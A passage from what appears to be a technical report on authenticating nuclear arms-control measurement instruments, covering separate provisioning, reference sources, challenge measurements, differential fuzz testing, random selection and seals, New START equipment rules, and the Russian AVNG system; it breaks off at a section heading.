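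Brotz and colleagues propose separate provisioning, in which the inspector writes the firmware and so doesn't have to search the host's program for a hidden switch. Their design extends the separation used in TRIS, where a "red" side processes the secret data and passes only a non-secret result to a "black" side that communicates with the user. The inspector's firmware runs in the red side, on the host's hardware. Each state supplies its own black side, so the inspector doesn't have to trust the host's display.

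The division makes both leaks and false results harder to arrange. Firmware written to leak a secret would need a way to send it out, which the host's hardware should not provide. Hardware built to give a false result would have to identify the relevant signal inside a program the host did not write.

The protection weakens if someone on one side helps the other. An insider at the host's laboratory could add a transmitter that the inspector's firmware is written to use. An insider on the inspecting side could give the host an early copy of the firmware, allowing the host to design a hardware trojan to fit it. Each state therefore still has to examine its own contribution as well as the other's.

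The host will probably see the firmware, because it has to certify any code that processes its secrets. If it can alter the hardware after reading the code, it can add a trojan that targets the result. The inspector could reduce this danger by requiring the host to deliver several identical hardware units before seeing the final firmware, and by keeping some for comparison.

The host also has to watch for firmware that leaks secrets through the result itself. For example, the light could turn green whenever a particular digit of the measured mass was even, which would leak one bit per measurement. The delay before the light came on could leak more, so Geelhood and colleagues want the output software to control the light's timing.

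Separate provisioning therefore moves much of the work of checking software from the inspector to the host. The host must read the source code, check that the compiler can be trusted, and confirm that the binary matches the source. The inspector must still examine the host's hardware, using the methods for checking chips.

*Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* proposes an FPGA, partly so that the same hardware can serve several sensors and engineers can reuse firmware they have already checked. This choice makes the host's task harder because an unfamiliar FPGA configuration file is hard to interpret. The host would have to rebuild the file from the inspector's source code and compare the two. For most FPGAs, the only complete tool for building that file is the manufacturer's, and its source code is closed. A backdoor inserted by that tool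 would appear in both states' builds, so the files would still match. Neither state could use diverse double-compiling to detect the backdoor without a second tool for the same chip. Independent developers have written open tools for some small FPGAs, which is a good reason to choose one of those.

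## Testing the working instrument with known and unexpected inputs

A backdoor that a closed design tool adds to every copy of a chip's configuration could go undetected in all the checks on parts and programs and still affect the instrument's results. The inspector therefore also tests the complete instrument, first with radioactive sources of known content and then with inputs that the host could not predict.

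### Who makes the reference sources

To test a plutonium instrument, the inspector needs plutonium that is not secret but resembles the items to be inspected. Shipping kilograms of plutonium across a border is difficult, so the host may have to supply the test sources as well as the instrument.

Russia made reference sources for the AVNG, its plutonium measurement system, as Livke, Hauck and colleagues describe in *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG*. The Mayak plant separated plutonium from the spent fuel of two types of power reactor and sealed it as oxide powder in four welded steel containers. The AVNG should show green for mass if an item contains more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, and green for isotopes if the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.10. The four sources fall on both sides of these thresholds.

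| Plutonium in the source | Plutonium-240/239 ratio | Correct mass light | Correct isotope light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.994 kg | 0.072 | Red | Green |
| 3.477 kg | 0.072 | Green | Green |
| 0.999 kg | 0.254 | Red | Red |
| 2.006 kg | 0.107 | Either (6 grams above the threshold) | Red |

One Russian institute measured the isotopes in ten samples of each mixture, another calculated the certified values and their errors, and a federal agency issued the certificates. If Russia were the inspected state, it would supply both the instrument and the standard used to test it, so a false certificate could hide a false calibration.

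The inspector can avoid relying on the certificate by repeating the tests that the Russian laboratories used to accept the sources. Gamma-ray spectra give the isotopic composition, and a calorimeter measures the heat from radioactive decay. Together, these give the plutonium mass. Neutron counting also checks the mass, which helps because the two heaviest sources produced too much heat for the Russian calorimeter. The material is unclassified, so the inspector can use their own detector and examine the whole spectrum. The inspector also needs to correct the certified values for decay over the sources' ten-year life.

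For the American demonstration system of 2000, Los Alamos used unclassified items from its own stock, as Johnson explains in *Sources and Thresholds for the United States Demonstration*. One source was five old reactor-fuel plates of about 25 grams each, arranged like a dumbbell. They should have failed the 500-gram mass test, the symmetry test and the isotope test, but Johnson expected chance variation to let them pass the isotope test about 2% of the time. An inspector who saw an unexpected green light would therefore have to repeat the measurement. Two chance passes in a row would occur about once in 2,500 attempts.

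The demonstration schedule also allowed only two measurements in open mode, so Johnson left out another oxide source.

### What a correct reading shows

Correct results from several sources show that the detector responds, the calibration is sound and the thresholds work for those sources. These tests would expose a broken amplifier, a wrong threshold or a switch that is always on, but not a switch that the host leaves off during the test.

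Testing with sources that should fail is essential. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) tested a system that images warheads while protecting their shape. The system accepted an item that should pass and rejected one that should fail, and they used these results to develop authentication procedures.

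Reference sources can also differ from warheads in ways that software could recognise. Plutonium-238 makes up about 0.95% of the plutonium in the AVNG sources with the lowest isotope ratio, whereas weapons plutonium normally contains less than 0.1%. Plutonium-238 emits its own gamma rays, so a host could program a switch to stay off whenever a germanium detector recorded too many of them.

Inspectors can test many more conditions with artificial data. Kouzes and colleagues suggest giving the analysis software synthesized spectra with shifted energies, blurred peaks or interfering radiation, to find where it fails. Geelhood and colleagues would let the inspector feed pulses from a signal generator into the front-end electronics. Either method is much faster than measuring radioactive material, but artificial data bypass the detector, so they cannot reveal a hidden switch inside it.

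### Challenge measurements

In 2009, Pitts proposed challenge measurements to expose the hidden switch used in a shell game. The inspector chooses an item or measurement condition unpredictably, so the host must decide whether to use the switch before knowing what the instrument will measure.

For example, the host's operator could start every measurement with nothing in front of the detector. The inspector would then draw lots. Nine times out of ten, staff would bring in the declared container. Otherwise, they would bring in an unclassified source that everyone knows should fail, and the container would wait for another draw. If the host had already activated the switch for a decoy, the instrument would show green for that source.

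If 20 of 100 containers hold decoys, the chance that the draw never selects the failing source while the switch is on is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the inspector has an 88% chance of exposing the fraud. The procedure adds about 11 measurements.

The draw must come after the host's last chance to send a signal, so the method still depends on a good shield and an instrument without spare inputs. It also fails if the switch responds to the decoy's own radiation, because the source meant to fail the test would not activate it.

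An inspector could instead change the conditions around a secret item, perhaps by placing a metal sheet between it and the detector. If a switch were forcing a green light, the light would stay green even with a very thick sheet in place. But the thickness at which a properly working instrument changes from green to red depends on the item, so each result can reveal something about it. If the inspector could choose the thickness each time, ten results could narrow a secret quantity to about one part in a thousand of its possible range, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The host will therefore want to limit the number of challenges and agree on the conditions beforehand.

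### Differential fuzz testing

Vavrek and colleagues from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed a more systematic way to test the instrument with unexpected inputs. They adapted fuzz testing, in which programmers give a program random inputs and see whether it crashes. Barton Miller, a member of the team, introduced that method in a 1990 study of Unix programs. The team combined it with differential testing, which compares the outputs of two versions of a program given the same inputs, and applied both methods to a radiation detector and its software.

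Their model assumes that the inspector supplies the instrument, as under New START, and has five steps.

1. The inspector runs the untampered instrument through a random sequence of settings and records the spectrum at each one. These spectra form the baseline.
2. The host takes the instrument for certification and may tamper with it.
3. The two sides measure the treaty items.
4. The host returns the instrument immediately, so that it cannot undo any tampering.
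5. The inspector repeats the same sequence and compares each new spectrum with its baseline.

The inspector keeps the sequence of settings secret because a host that knew the settings could measure the correct spectrum for each one and program the instrument to replay those spectra. The settings can include the detector voltage, amplifier gain, pulse processing time, and system clock.

Because the test uses the instrument's final spectra, it can detect changes in the hardware, firmware, libraries or environment variables even if inspectors don't know the cause in advance. It could therefore detect the altered library that a hash of the main program misses.

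Two spectra from an honest instrument will differ because radioactive decay is random. Vavrek and colleagues measure the difference with

χ²/ν = (1/J) Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ)

where pⱼ is the baseline count in energy channel j, p′ⱼ is the new count, and J is the number of channels. A count of n varies by about √n, so its variance is about n, and the variance of the difference between two counts is about their sum. Each term therefore averages about 1 when only chance is at work. Counts of 100 and 120 in a channel give 400/220, or 1.8, while counts of 100 and 200 give 10,000/300, or 33.

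A result far above 1 indicates that the instrument has changed. A result far below 1 is also suspicious, because the spectra are more alike than expected from chance, and an exact replay of the baseline would give zero.

### The sodium iodide demonstration

Vavrek and colleagues tested the method on a 4-inch (10-centimetre) cube of sodium iodide, a crystal that gives off light when gamma rays strike it. A small Linux computer recorded the spectra in 1,024 channels. For each sequence they made 100 30-second measurements of a caesium-137 source, which took at least 50 minutes. They kept the voltage at 1,000 volts and varied the gain and pulse time at random.

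In one of two simulated attacks, code in the instrument duplicated 10% of the gamma rays when the clock read between 2 and 3 pm. The inspector's test sequence set the clock to random times between 1 and 4 pm. With an untampered instrument, all 100 comparisons gave values below an alarm threshold of 2. After the tampering, 38 exceeded it. About a third of the random times fell within the attack hour, so the code should have acted in about 33 tests, give or take five.

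This range of times made the test more likely to detect the attack, although an inspector would know the agreed hour of the inspection and could concentrate on it. If the inspector had spread the 100 times over a whole week, on average fewer than one would have fallen within the attack hour.

The count attack was meant to hide missing material by correcting any unexpected total. The random settings also changed the total, so the code altered the data as it would for a decoy. Of the 100 comparisons, 70 exceeded the threshold, which the team had raised to 4. In one example, the code had removed 56% of the counts.

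The team needed the higher threshold because the detector was unstable. Temperature affects the amplification in the photomultiplier tube, which turns the crystal's light into an electrical signal, and any drift in amplification stretches or squeezes the spectrum. Even with the higher threshold, the first comparison on the untampered instrument gave a false alarm, perhaps because the detector had just started up.

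The team made both runs in the same place within a few hours. In a real inspection, the runs could be weeks apart in different countries. Electronics that correct for drift would help, but they would add complexity and give the host another place to hide a switch. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that treaty instruments might use a more stable detector material, such as cadmium zinc telluride.

### Counting noise and false alarms

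The inspector has to measure long enough to distinguish fraud from chance. Geelhood and colleagues used a threshold of five standard deviations for the doorway radiation sensors at Mayak. With a background of 25 counts, the standard deviation is 5, so a container passing through the doorway would have to add at least 25 counts to meet that threshold.

By the same standard, the inspector needs about 5,000 counts in each run to detect a 10% change between two runs. If each run records about N counts, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about √(2N). Setting the 10% change, 0.1N, equal to 5√(2N) gives N = 5,000. Detecting a 1% change would require 500,000 counts per run.

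Comparing every channel takes many more counts than comparing totals. For a 10% excess to raise the average χ²/ν from 1 to the threshold of 2 across 1,024 channels, each run needs about 215,000 counts. But the channel comparison can detect changes that do not change the total, such as a peak that has moved to a different energy. The inspector can use both comparisons on the same data.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. If the inspector sets the alarm at three standard deviations in either direction, chance will trigger it in 0.27% of comparisons. In 200 independent comparisons, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9973²⁰⁰, or about 42%. If one alarm were enough for an accusation, an honest host would be accused that often.

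Raising the alarm threshold to 3.7 standard deviations would reduce the probability to about 4%, but detecting the same fraud would then take about 50% more counts. The inspector can also consider the number of alarms, since chance would not produce 38 in 100, and can repeat any test that triggered an alarm, because a chance alarm is very unlikely to recur. Geelhood and colleagues similarly preferred to remeasure a container that had failed through measurement error rather than tolerate more failures.

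### Switches that could escape

Vavrek and colleagues suggest using standard uranium and plutonium sources in the fuzz tests to catch a switch that acts only on weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, although these sources are harder to transport and handle than caesium. A host could still program the switch to ignore the test sources if they differed from warhead material, as the AVNG sources do.

A host could also have the switch check the gain and pulse time first and act only if both were normal. This would be harder to detect than the count attack, whose code responded to unusual totals. Settings chosen at random from a continuous range would almost never match the normal ones exactly, so the inspector should repeat the normal settings many times while changing only the clock.

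An inspector may not have weeks to test millions of combinations. If the two states have built several identical instruments, the inspector could run a different sequence on each at the same time. Vavrek and colleagues also suggest recording how much processor time each measurement takes, since altering data takes computing power, but they have not tested this.

Fuzz testing is harder with an information barrier because the red and green lights may provide only one to six bits, and a 10% change in the counts may not change any of the lights. An open mode would help by letting the inspector compare full spectra during tests on unclassified sources. *Testing the AVNG* reports tests with such sources in both open and secure modes.

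Rules that require simple equipment also make this testing harder, because they leave the inspector fewer settings to vary. An instrument with one button and a fixed gain may have little to fuzz besides the clock and the source.

A related approach tests only the software, not the detector or its electronics. Berkeley Lab describes a technique that runs a compiled program on a wide range of inputs and tracks which parts of the code they reach, so the tester can concentrate on inputs that reach new parts. A computer can try these inputs far faster than a detector can measure a source.

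### Testing before and after the secret measurement

In the model's fifth step, the inspector repeats the test sequence after the treaty measurement, when the host can no longer prepare the instrument for a decoy. But if malicious code had already deleted itself, the results would match the baseline. Vavrek and colleagues therefore suggest running the sequence before the treaty measurement, or both before and after, if the treaty permits it.

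Before the inspection, the inspector would test the instrument with its clock set to the hour of the inspection, which would activate the clock attack. If the code deleted itself after acting once, it would trigger an alarm during the test and be gone before the decoy arrived. But the alarm would not recur when the inspector repeated the test, so it would look like a chance false alarm. The inspector should therefore copy the instrument's memory before repeating any suspicious test.

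If the inspector tests the instrument before the treaty measurement, they have to keep it in sight until the measurement begins, or the host could install the switch before then. A host that wants to be the last to have private access to the instrument may find this hard to accept.

Testing the instrument afterwards may also be difficult to negotiate if it has measured a secret item. The host may fear that traces of the data remain in memory and refuse to let the inspector operate the instrument in open mode. The instrument will probably have to stay in the host's country, so any later test would take place at the host's site, after the two sides had agreed on how to clear the memory. Clearing it could erase evidence of a switch.

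### Comparing the instrument with a trusted copy

The method needs a baseline from an instrument that the inspector knows is trustworthy. If the host built the instrument with the switch already in it, the baseline would record the altered behaviour, and the second run would match it. Even an inspector who supplied the instrument cannot add new settings to the baseline after the host has had it.

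*Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) addresses this by comparing the instrument with a "golden copy" that stays in the inspector's laboratory. The inspector can run any new sequence on both. If the host built the instrument, the inspector would need to build the copy or examine it thoroughly, because another unit from the host could contain the same switch.

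No two detectors behave identically, so the team tested the method with three sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers, one of them dating from 1985 or earlier. They calibrated each detector's energy scale separately using europium-154, which emits gamma rays at several known energies. They then measured caesium-137 at the same 100 random settings on each detector. The malicious code duplicated half of the gamma rays whenever the clock showed a Sunday, and the times in the inspector's sequence came from the previous seven days.

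Without any attack, comparisons between different detectors typically gave χ²/ν values of about 3 to 15, so a fixed threshold of 2 or 4 would have raised constant alarms. These values followed a curve that depended on pulse time. The Sunday measurements stood clearly above this curve when Li and colleagues plotted the results against pulse time, but did not stand out clearly in plots against gain or test order. The attack was visible even when the two detectors came from different manufacturers and differed in how sharply they separated energies.

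The team identified the attack by eye and had not yet developed an automatic alarm. A smaller fraud would be much harder to see. An attack that duplicates a fraction f of the counts raises χ²/ν by an amount roughly proportional to f²/(2 + f). Duplicating 10% of the gamma rays would therefore add only about a twentieth as much as duplicating 50%, and ordinary differences between detectors could hide it. Li and colleagues say researchers should test smaller fractions and more detectors, including damaged ones, because damage or wear could also trigger an alarm.

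## Picking units at random and guarding them between uses

Testing or examining a unit gives the inspector confidence in that unit alone, and only until someone else has been alone with it. Certification gives the host assurance that lasts no longer, so each side wants to be the last to handle the instrument in private. A 2012 slide by MacArthur and colleagues gives "we build it; we get it last" as the traditional position of both sides.

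A joint final check is not enough, because neither side wants to show the other what it looks for. MacArthur and colleagues expect the two sides to share the places where they can open and probe the instrument, but not their procedures.

### The Los Alamos procedure

In the paper that went with the slides, MacArthur and colleagues proposed a procedure with six steps.

1. The two states develop the instrument together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
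2. The host examines several identical copies in private and certifies all of them.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home. Both sides seal the remaining copies as spares.
4. The inspector's specialists examine the copies they took home.
5. The two sides test the chosen copy together in the host's facility.
6. They use it for the inspection.

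The host gets the last private look at every copy, including the one that will measure its warheads. The inspector can then examine other copies, which should be identical, in private and without limit. Specialists can take these apart down to the silicon because the copies leave the country before measuring any secret item and so hold no secrets. When the host certifies the copies, it does not know which will go to the vault and which to the inspector's laboratory, so the inspector may end up examining any copy the host alters.

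MacArthur and colleagues do not say whether the inspection should wait for the laboratory's findings. If it waits, someone has to guard the chosen copy throughout the examination, which could take months for a complex chip. If it goes ahead, the inspector may not learn that the host tampered with the copies until the host has dismantled the objects and the real warheads are elsewhere.

### What the random choice is worth

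The paper gives no probabilities, but they are easy to work out. Suppose the host presents ten copies, the inspector picks one for use and takes three home, and the examination finds any tampering. The host has altered d copies. It succeeds if the copy in use is an altered one and the three in the laboratory are all clean. The chance of this is

P = (d/10) × C(10 − d, 3) / C(9, 3)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two altered copies, the chance that the inspector picks one of them for use is 2 in 10. One altered copy then remains among the other nine, and the three that go home are all clean in 56 of the 84 possible selections. The product is 13.3%.

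| Copies altered | Altered copy used, nothing found | Laboratory finds an altered copy | Altered copies only among the spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 83.3% | 7.1% |

The host does best by altering two copies, and even then the inspector is four times as likely to catch the host as to be fooled. Whether a 13.3% chance of fooling the inspector is low enough depends on what the host stands to gain and what it would suffer if caught.

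Taking more copies home helps only up to a point. A host that alters one of ten copies has a 10% chance of seeing it used, however many of the others the inspector examines, because nobody examines the copy in use. Presenting more copies is not enough by itself either. If the host presents 20 copies and the inspector takes three home, the host's best chance of having an altered copy used undetected is still 11.7%, but it falls to 5.3% if the inspector takes nine home.

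The inspector should also have the host fix and seal the items to be measured before anyone picks the instrument. The host knows which copies it altered, so if it can still choose the items after the pick, it will present a decoy when an altered copy is in use and a real warhead otherwise. If the host has already sealed decoys and has altered two copies, there is an 80% chance that a clean instrument will be picked and will show red.

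All of this assumes that the laboratory can recognise the switch. If it cannot, the second factor in the formula becomes 1 and the host's chance of success is d/10, so a host that alters all ten copies succeeds every time. Suppose instead that the host alters all ten and the laboratory has a chance q of finding the switch in each copy it examines. If the three examinations are independent, the host succeeds with probability (1 − q)³, which is 0.1% when q is 90%, 12.5% when q is 50%, and 51% when q is 20%. But the examinations are unlikely to be independent. A laboratory that misses a switch in the first copy because the switch is part of the agreed design, or is built from standard cells that look alike under the microscope, will miss it in the other two for the same reason.

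*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) objects that specialists often treat random selection as a panacea. Random selection moves the examination to a place where the inspector has time and equipment, but it does not replace the examination.

### Choosing chips and modules

The inspector can also select individual parts. If a share f of a large batch of chips is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen samples include at least one bad chip is

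1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of including a bad chip, the inspector needs 5 samples if half the batch is bad, 29 if a tenth is, and 299 if one in a hundred is. A host can avoid detection by altering very few chips, but then the chip used in the instrument will probably be genuine. If the instrument has one critical chip, the host's chance of getting an altered one into it undetected is f(1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the fraction of chips altered and n is the number sampled. Against 29 samples, the host does best by altering about one chip in 30, which gives it about a 1.2% chance of success. Chips are cheap enough for an inspector to destroy 29 of them, whereas 30 complete instruments might cost more than the inspection.

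For this reason MacArthur and colleagues want instruments made of modules. Their example is a neutron counter built from six polyethylene slabs, each holding its own small detector, with a germanium detector for gamma rays underneath. An inspector can carry a slab home much more easily than the whole counter. They worry more about a module's size than its complexity, because specialists with enough time at home can work through a complicated module. That is reasonable for a circuit board of separate components but too hopeful for a modern chip, which no published method can fully examine. Modules can also be too small, since the inspector may lose track of a small item on the table.

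A drawback of modules is that an altered one can be more likely to be used than examined. Suppose the host presents twelve slabs, and six go into the counter and three go to the inspectors' laboratory. A single altered slab then has a 50% chance of being used and a 25% chance of being examined. But each slab in the counter supplies only about a sixth of the neutron count, so the altered one would have to inflate its own count by about 60% to raise the total by 10%. Testing each slab with the same source would reveal a difference that large.

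### How a host could steer the choice

The percentages hold only if the choice is random, and people are bad at choosing randomly. Hauck and colleagues examined this problem with an organisational psychologist at Los Alamos, drawing on research into stage magic. In a technique called forcing, a magician leads a spectator to take a particular card while believing the choice was free.

A host could also steer the inspectors' choice through practical constraints that look reasonable. Inspectors who are short of time may pick the two units with the longest power cords because those are easiest to set up, or the ones nearest the door. People also tend to choose an object they have looked at for longer, then invent reasons for the choice. If the host altered one copy of ten and could steer the inspectors to use it half the time, its chance of success would rise from 10% under random selection to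 50%.

Dice are a cheap remedy, provided the inspectors bring them. Hauck and colleagues also suggest that inspectors pick two units at the same time, decide only afterwards which to use and which to examine, and sometimes swap them at the last minute. No inspector should choose alone. Team members should be of equal rank, so that nobody can overrule the others, and they need somewhere to talk out of the host's hearing.

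The host could also let the inspectors choose freely and then exchange the unit. People often fail to notice that an object has changed if something else holds their attention, and most of them wrongly believe they would notice. The host could distract the inspectors with a fire alarm, a medical emergency or a birthday cake. Repeating a harmless movement many times also makes people stop watching for a harmful one. Hauck and colleagues therefore want each unit to go into a sealed container as soon as the inspectors have picked it.

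The host can replace the unit chosen for use with an altered one, or alter every copy and put clean ones in the boxes bound for the inspector's laboratory. The laboratory would then report, correctly, that the copies it received were genuine.

### Guarding the chosen units

After choosing the units at random, inspectors have to guard two sets of equipment. The copies they take home are easier to guard because the inspectors travel with them. The copy that will be used stays in the host's building, perhaps far from any border, and the inspectors cannot stay with it. The host also has to guard this copy to keep its certification valid, but this is easier for the host because it owns the building and employs the guards.

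Seals are the main tool for guarding units between uses. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a seal is meant only to record that someone has entered, not to keep people out the way a lock does. A joint seal usually means that each side puts its own seal on the same container, so neither can open it alone without the other finding out.

Seals have a poor record against skilled attackers. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* describes how Los Alamos specialists tested 79 kinds of non-electronic seal, several of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. They found quick, low-tech ways to defeat every one. Price was a poor guide to security. The laboratory later extended the work to hundreds of seals, including electronic ones. Their prices differed by a factor of 10,000, and the laboratory defeated all of them with tools almost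 anyone could get.

These results show what a practised attacker can do, and a host would have months to practise. They do not measure how often an inspector who knows the particular attack would miss it. The specialists also thought that small, cheap changes would greatly improve many of the seals. Even so, an inspector should treat an intact seal as weak evidence when the host has had the container to itself for six months.

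Adding a camera helps because, as Kouzes and colleagues point out, the host then has to defeat two different devices at the same time. If it had a 50% chance of getting past the seal unnoticed and a 20% chance of getting past the camera, it would get past both 10% of the time. This assumes that the two fail independently, but a long power cut could stop the camera and also give the host enough time to defeat the seal.

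Kouzes and colleagues set out three levels of protection. For modest confidence, they would put passive seals on the instrument and its test sources. For medium confidence, they would add active devices, which monitor continuously, to selected rooms and equipment. For higher confidence, they would put active devices on the instrument, the sources and the rooms, and keep all the equipment under video surveillance. They add that completing the measures listed for a level is not enough to reach it.

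Another approach is to mark the instrument with a random physical pattern, which is much harder for the host to copy than a serial number. Under New START, the inspected state put a number on each of its own missiles, using its own technology, and nothing in the number itself would prevent a state from painting it on a second missile. Around 1990, Sandia developed a missile tag made of clear plastic full of tiny reflective mineral flakes. A reading device photographs the tag under lights from several directions, and a forger would have to place thousands of flakes at the right angles. The IAEA has long used a simpler version, a metal seal with random scratches inside its cap. Its staff photograph the scratches before issuing the seal and compare them when it comes back.

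A marker of this kind shows that the surface in front of the inspector is the one they photographed, but not whether the circuit board behind it has been altered. The host might cut through the back of the case, or lift the tag off whole and put it back, so the inspector should place markers across the seams and screws and check the rest of the case for repaired holes, as Sandia did with TRIS. The inspector also has to use their own device to read the markers, because otherwise that device would need authenticating too.

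Hauck and colleagues observe that the inspector's overall confidence is the product of their confidence in each element. If the inspector is 90% confident in each of four elements (the choice, the examination, and the custody of each of the two sets of equipment), their overall confidence is 66%. Backing up a seal with a camera raises confidence in custody but cannot make up for a poor examination.

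### Repairs and replacements

Equipment that stays in service for years will break, and a repair gives the host's technicians a legitimate reason to open the case. The inspector then has to authenticate the system again. Kouzes and colleagues add that instruments used only occasionally may need reauthentication before every use. Checks on instruments that run continuously have to fit around the facility's work.

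The simplest repair is to replace the whole unit or module with one of the jointly sealed spares, so nobody has to solder anything in the vault. But a host could break a clean instrument on purpose to get another draw. In the example with ten copies and three taken home, one forced replacement raises the host's best chance of having an altered copy used at least once undetected from 13.3% to 24.4%. If the inspector takes one more copy home for each replacement, that chance drops only to 20%. The states could instead limit the number of replacements, or add new copies to the pool and draw again. They would also want to know why a unit failed, although the inspector may not be allowed to examine one that has measured secret items.

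Kouzes and colleagues note that parts that work correctly alone may not work correctly together, so the complete instrument needs to be tested after a module is replaced. The inspector should also repeat any earlier comparison with a baseline, including fuzz tests, because a new detector will have slightly different characteristics.

### How New START handled equipment

New START, the latest treaty to put such rules into practice between the two largest nuclear powers, set them out in its *Annex on Inspection Activities*. Inspectors normally brought their own neutron detectors, but the annex also allowed detectors supplied by the inspected state if the treaty's joint commission agreed. The inspectors watched as the host's escorts took readings to show that an object declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear.

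The 30-day rule in the annex is narrower than Vavrek and colleagues' description suggests. Before using its detectors for the first time, the inspecting state had to hand over one sample of each model for purchase or examination, and the host had up to 30 days to say whether it accepted them. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which handled the implementation of the earlier START treaty, had adopted a very similar rule.

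After acceptance, the inspecting state could bring one to three sets of equipment to each airport where its teams arrived. The host could examine the sets for up to eight hours. They then stayed at the airport between inspections, in the inspecting state's tamper-proof containers inside a secure room. The host could provide containers that carried the inspecting state's locks and seals. No one could reach the equipment unless representatives of both states were present.

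When a team arrived, it checked the containers, picked one set, and had up to four hours to confirm that it worked. It could also bring an extra set to use if every stored container showed signs of tampering. Picking one of the stored sets is a small-scale form of random selection. If the team chose at random among three sets, one that the host had altered without leaving a trace would be used a third of the time. The annex did not make taking working sets home for examination part of the routine, so the formula's second factor would not help the inspector.

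The team tested whether the detector worked by first taking two background readings, which had to agree within 30%. They then put a small neutron source against the detector and compared its sensitivity with the laboratory value, allowing a difference of 15%. This test would find a broken or weakened detector, but not code set to activate at a particular hour. Vavrek and colleagues note that the procedure included little or no testing of the counter's software for tampering.

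The measurement was simple enough to leave little room for argument. The escorts measured the background, and the inspectors added four times its square root to set the limit for a non-nuclear object. With a background of 100 counts, an object passed if it gave 140 counts or fewer. A cheating host would have wanted this detector to read low, whereas it would want an instrument that confirms warheads to read high.

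The inspected state supplied the camera for recording disputed objects, and its escort took the pictures. It also supplied the satellite receivers that inspectors used to confirm they had arrived at the right missile silo. The inspectors tested two receivers at two surveyed reference points, one chosen by the escort and one by an inspector. Each reading had to agree within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, about 370 metres on the ground in the north–south direction. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a case, which the escort kept until the group reached the silo. If the seal was broken, the inspectors recorded this in their report and continued the inspection.

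The rules for detectors supplied by the host were the same as those for the inspector's own, with the roles reversed. The host would have had to provide a sample and documents explaining the design, and the inspecting state's representatives could partly dismantle the stored sets and seal them. If all the containers showed signs of tampering, the inspectors could examine the sets again, which could delay the inspection by up to 12 hours. If the seals were intact but none of the sets worked, the inspection went ahead without them, and the host had to explain the possible cause. A host could have exploited that rule to keep a particular object from being measured, although an unexplained failure of every set would have been suspicious.

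These rules suited a counter whose result everyone could see. An instrument behind an information barrier would need much more, starting with copies the inspector could take home and destroy.

### After the treaty

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Nobody had used its inspection rules since the pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast episode recorded around the time of the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked about a successor. Six months later, the talks had not taken place. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had not taken up Moscow's offer to keep the main limits for a time and that, according to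 a source, the two sides had no dialogue.

The United States wants China included in any new agreement. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which cites the Russian broadcaster RT, reports that on 19 October President Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with the Russian and Chinese leaders at a summit in China in November. The next day, the Kremlin's spokesman called for negotiations to resume urgently and said he expected them to be long and complicated.

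An agreement among three states would slightly ease the last-possession problem for the inspectors. If two inspecting states each took three of the ten copies home, the host's best chance of cheating undetected would fall from 13.3% to 10%. To get that 10% chance, the host would have to alter a single copy and accept a 60% risk of discovery. The two inspecting states would also have to agree on who guards the copy in use, and each would have to consider whether the other might help the host.

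## The Russian-built AVNG plutonium measurement system

The New START rules suited a neutron counter whose reading everyone could see. Russia and the United States have also tried out an instrument that hides its data, the AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays). VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it with American money and demonstrated it to American observers in June 2009. The builders, operators and plutonium test sources all came from Russia, which would have been the host country in an inspection.

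### From the Trilateral Initiative to a contract

The AVNG grew out of the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002. According to Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, the aim was to let the two countries place weapons material under IAEA monitoring irreversibly and indefinitely while it was still in classified form. The IAEA already had good instruments for measuring plutonium, but they would have revealed classified data to its inspectors.

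*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) reports that experts from the three sides began looking for a solution in December 1997. They also had a calibration problem. Ideally, inspectors would test an instrument with items taken from the stock under inspection and measured independently. They cannot do this with classified items, so they have to use unclassified sources that may be "quite unlike the inventory to be verified."

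American laboratories built two forerunners of the AVNG and showed the first at a Trilateral Initiative workshop at Los Alamos in June 1999. The second was the American demonstration system of 2000, built for the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration, which took place outside the initiative but involved many of the same experts. Like the later AVNG, this system checked plutonium presence, isotopic ratio and mass, but it also checked symmetry, age and the absence of oxide. The American team measured two unclassified sources in open mode and then a real nuclear weapon component in secure mode. The Russian visitors then chose one of the two sources, and the team measured it again in secure mode to show that the lights gave the same answers as before. Afterwards the visitors could walk up to the equipment.

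Both prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. Langner and colleagues report that the causes took a long time to find because secure mode gave no diagnostic information. An inspector could not have distinguished such a fault from a hidden switch triggered by the mode. Langner and colleagues suggested that future systems might let the host read error codes privately through a barrier that blocks any return signal. The inspector would have to authenticate that barrier too.

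The parties signed the contract for a Russian instrument in Vienna on 30 November 2001, according to *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* (Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, 2010). The goal was a prototype that could work in the Mayak store. The Trilateral Initiative ended the next year, but work on the AVNG continued.

### How the instrument worked

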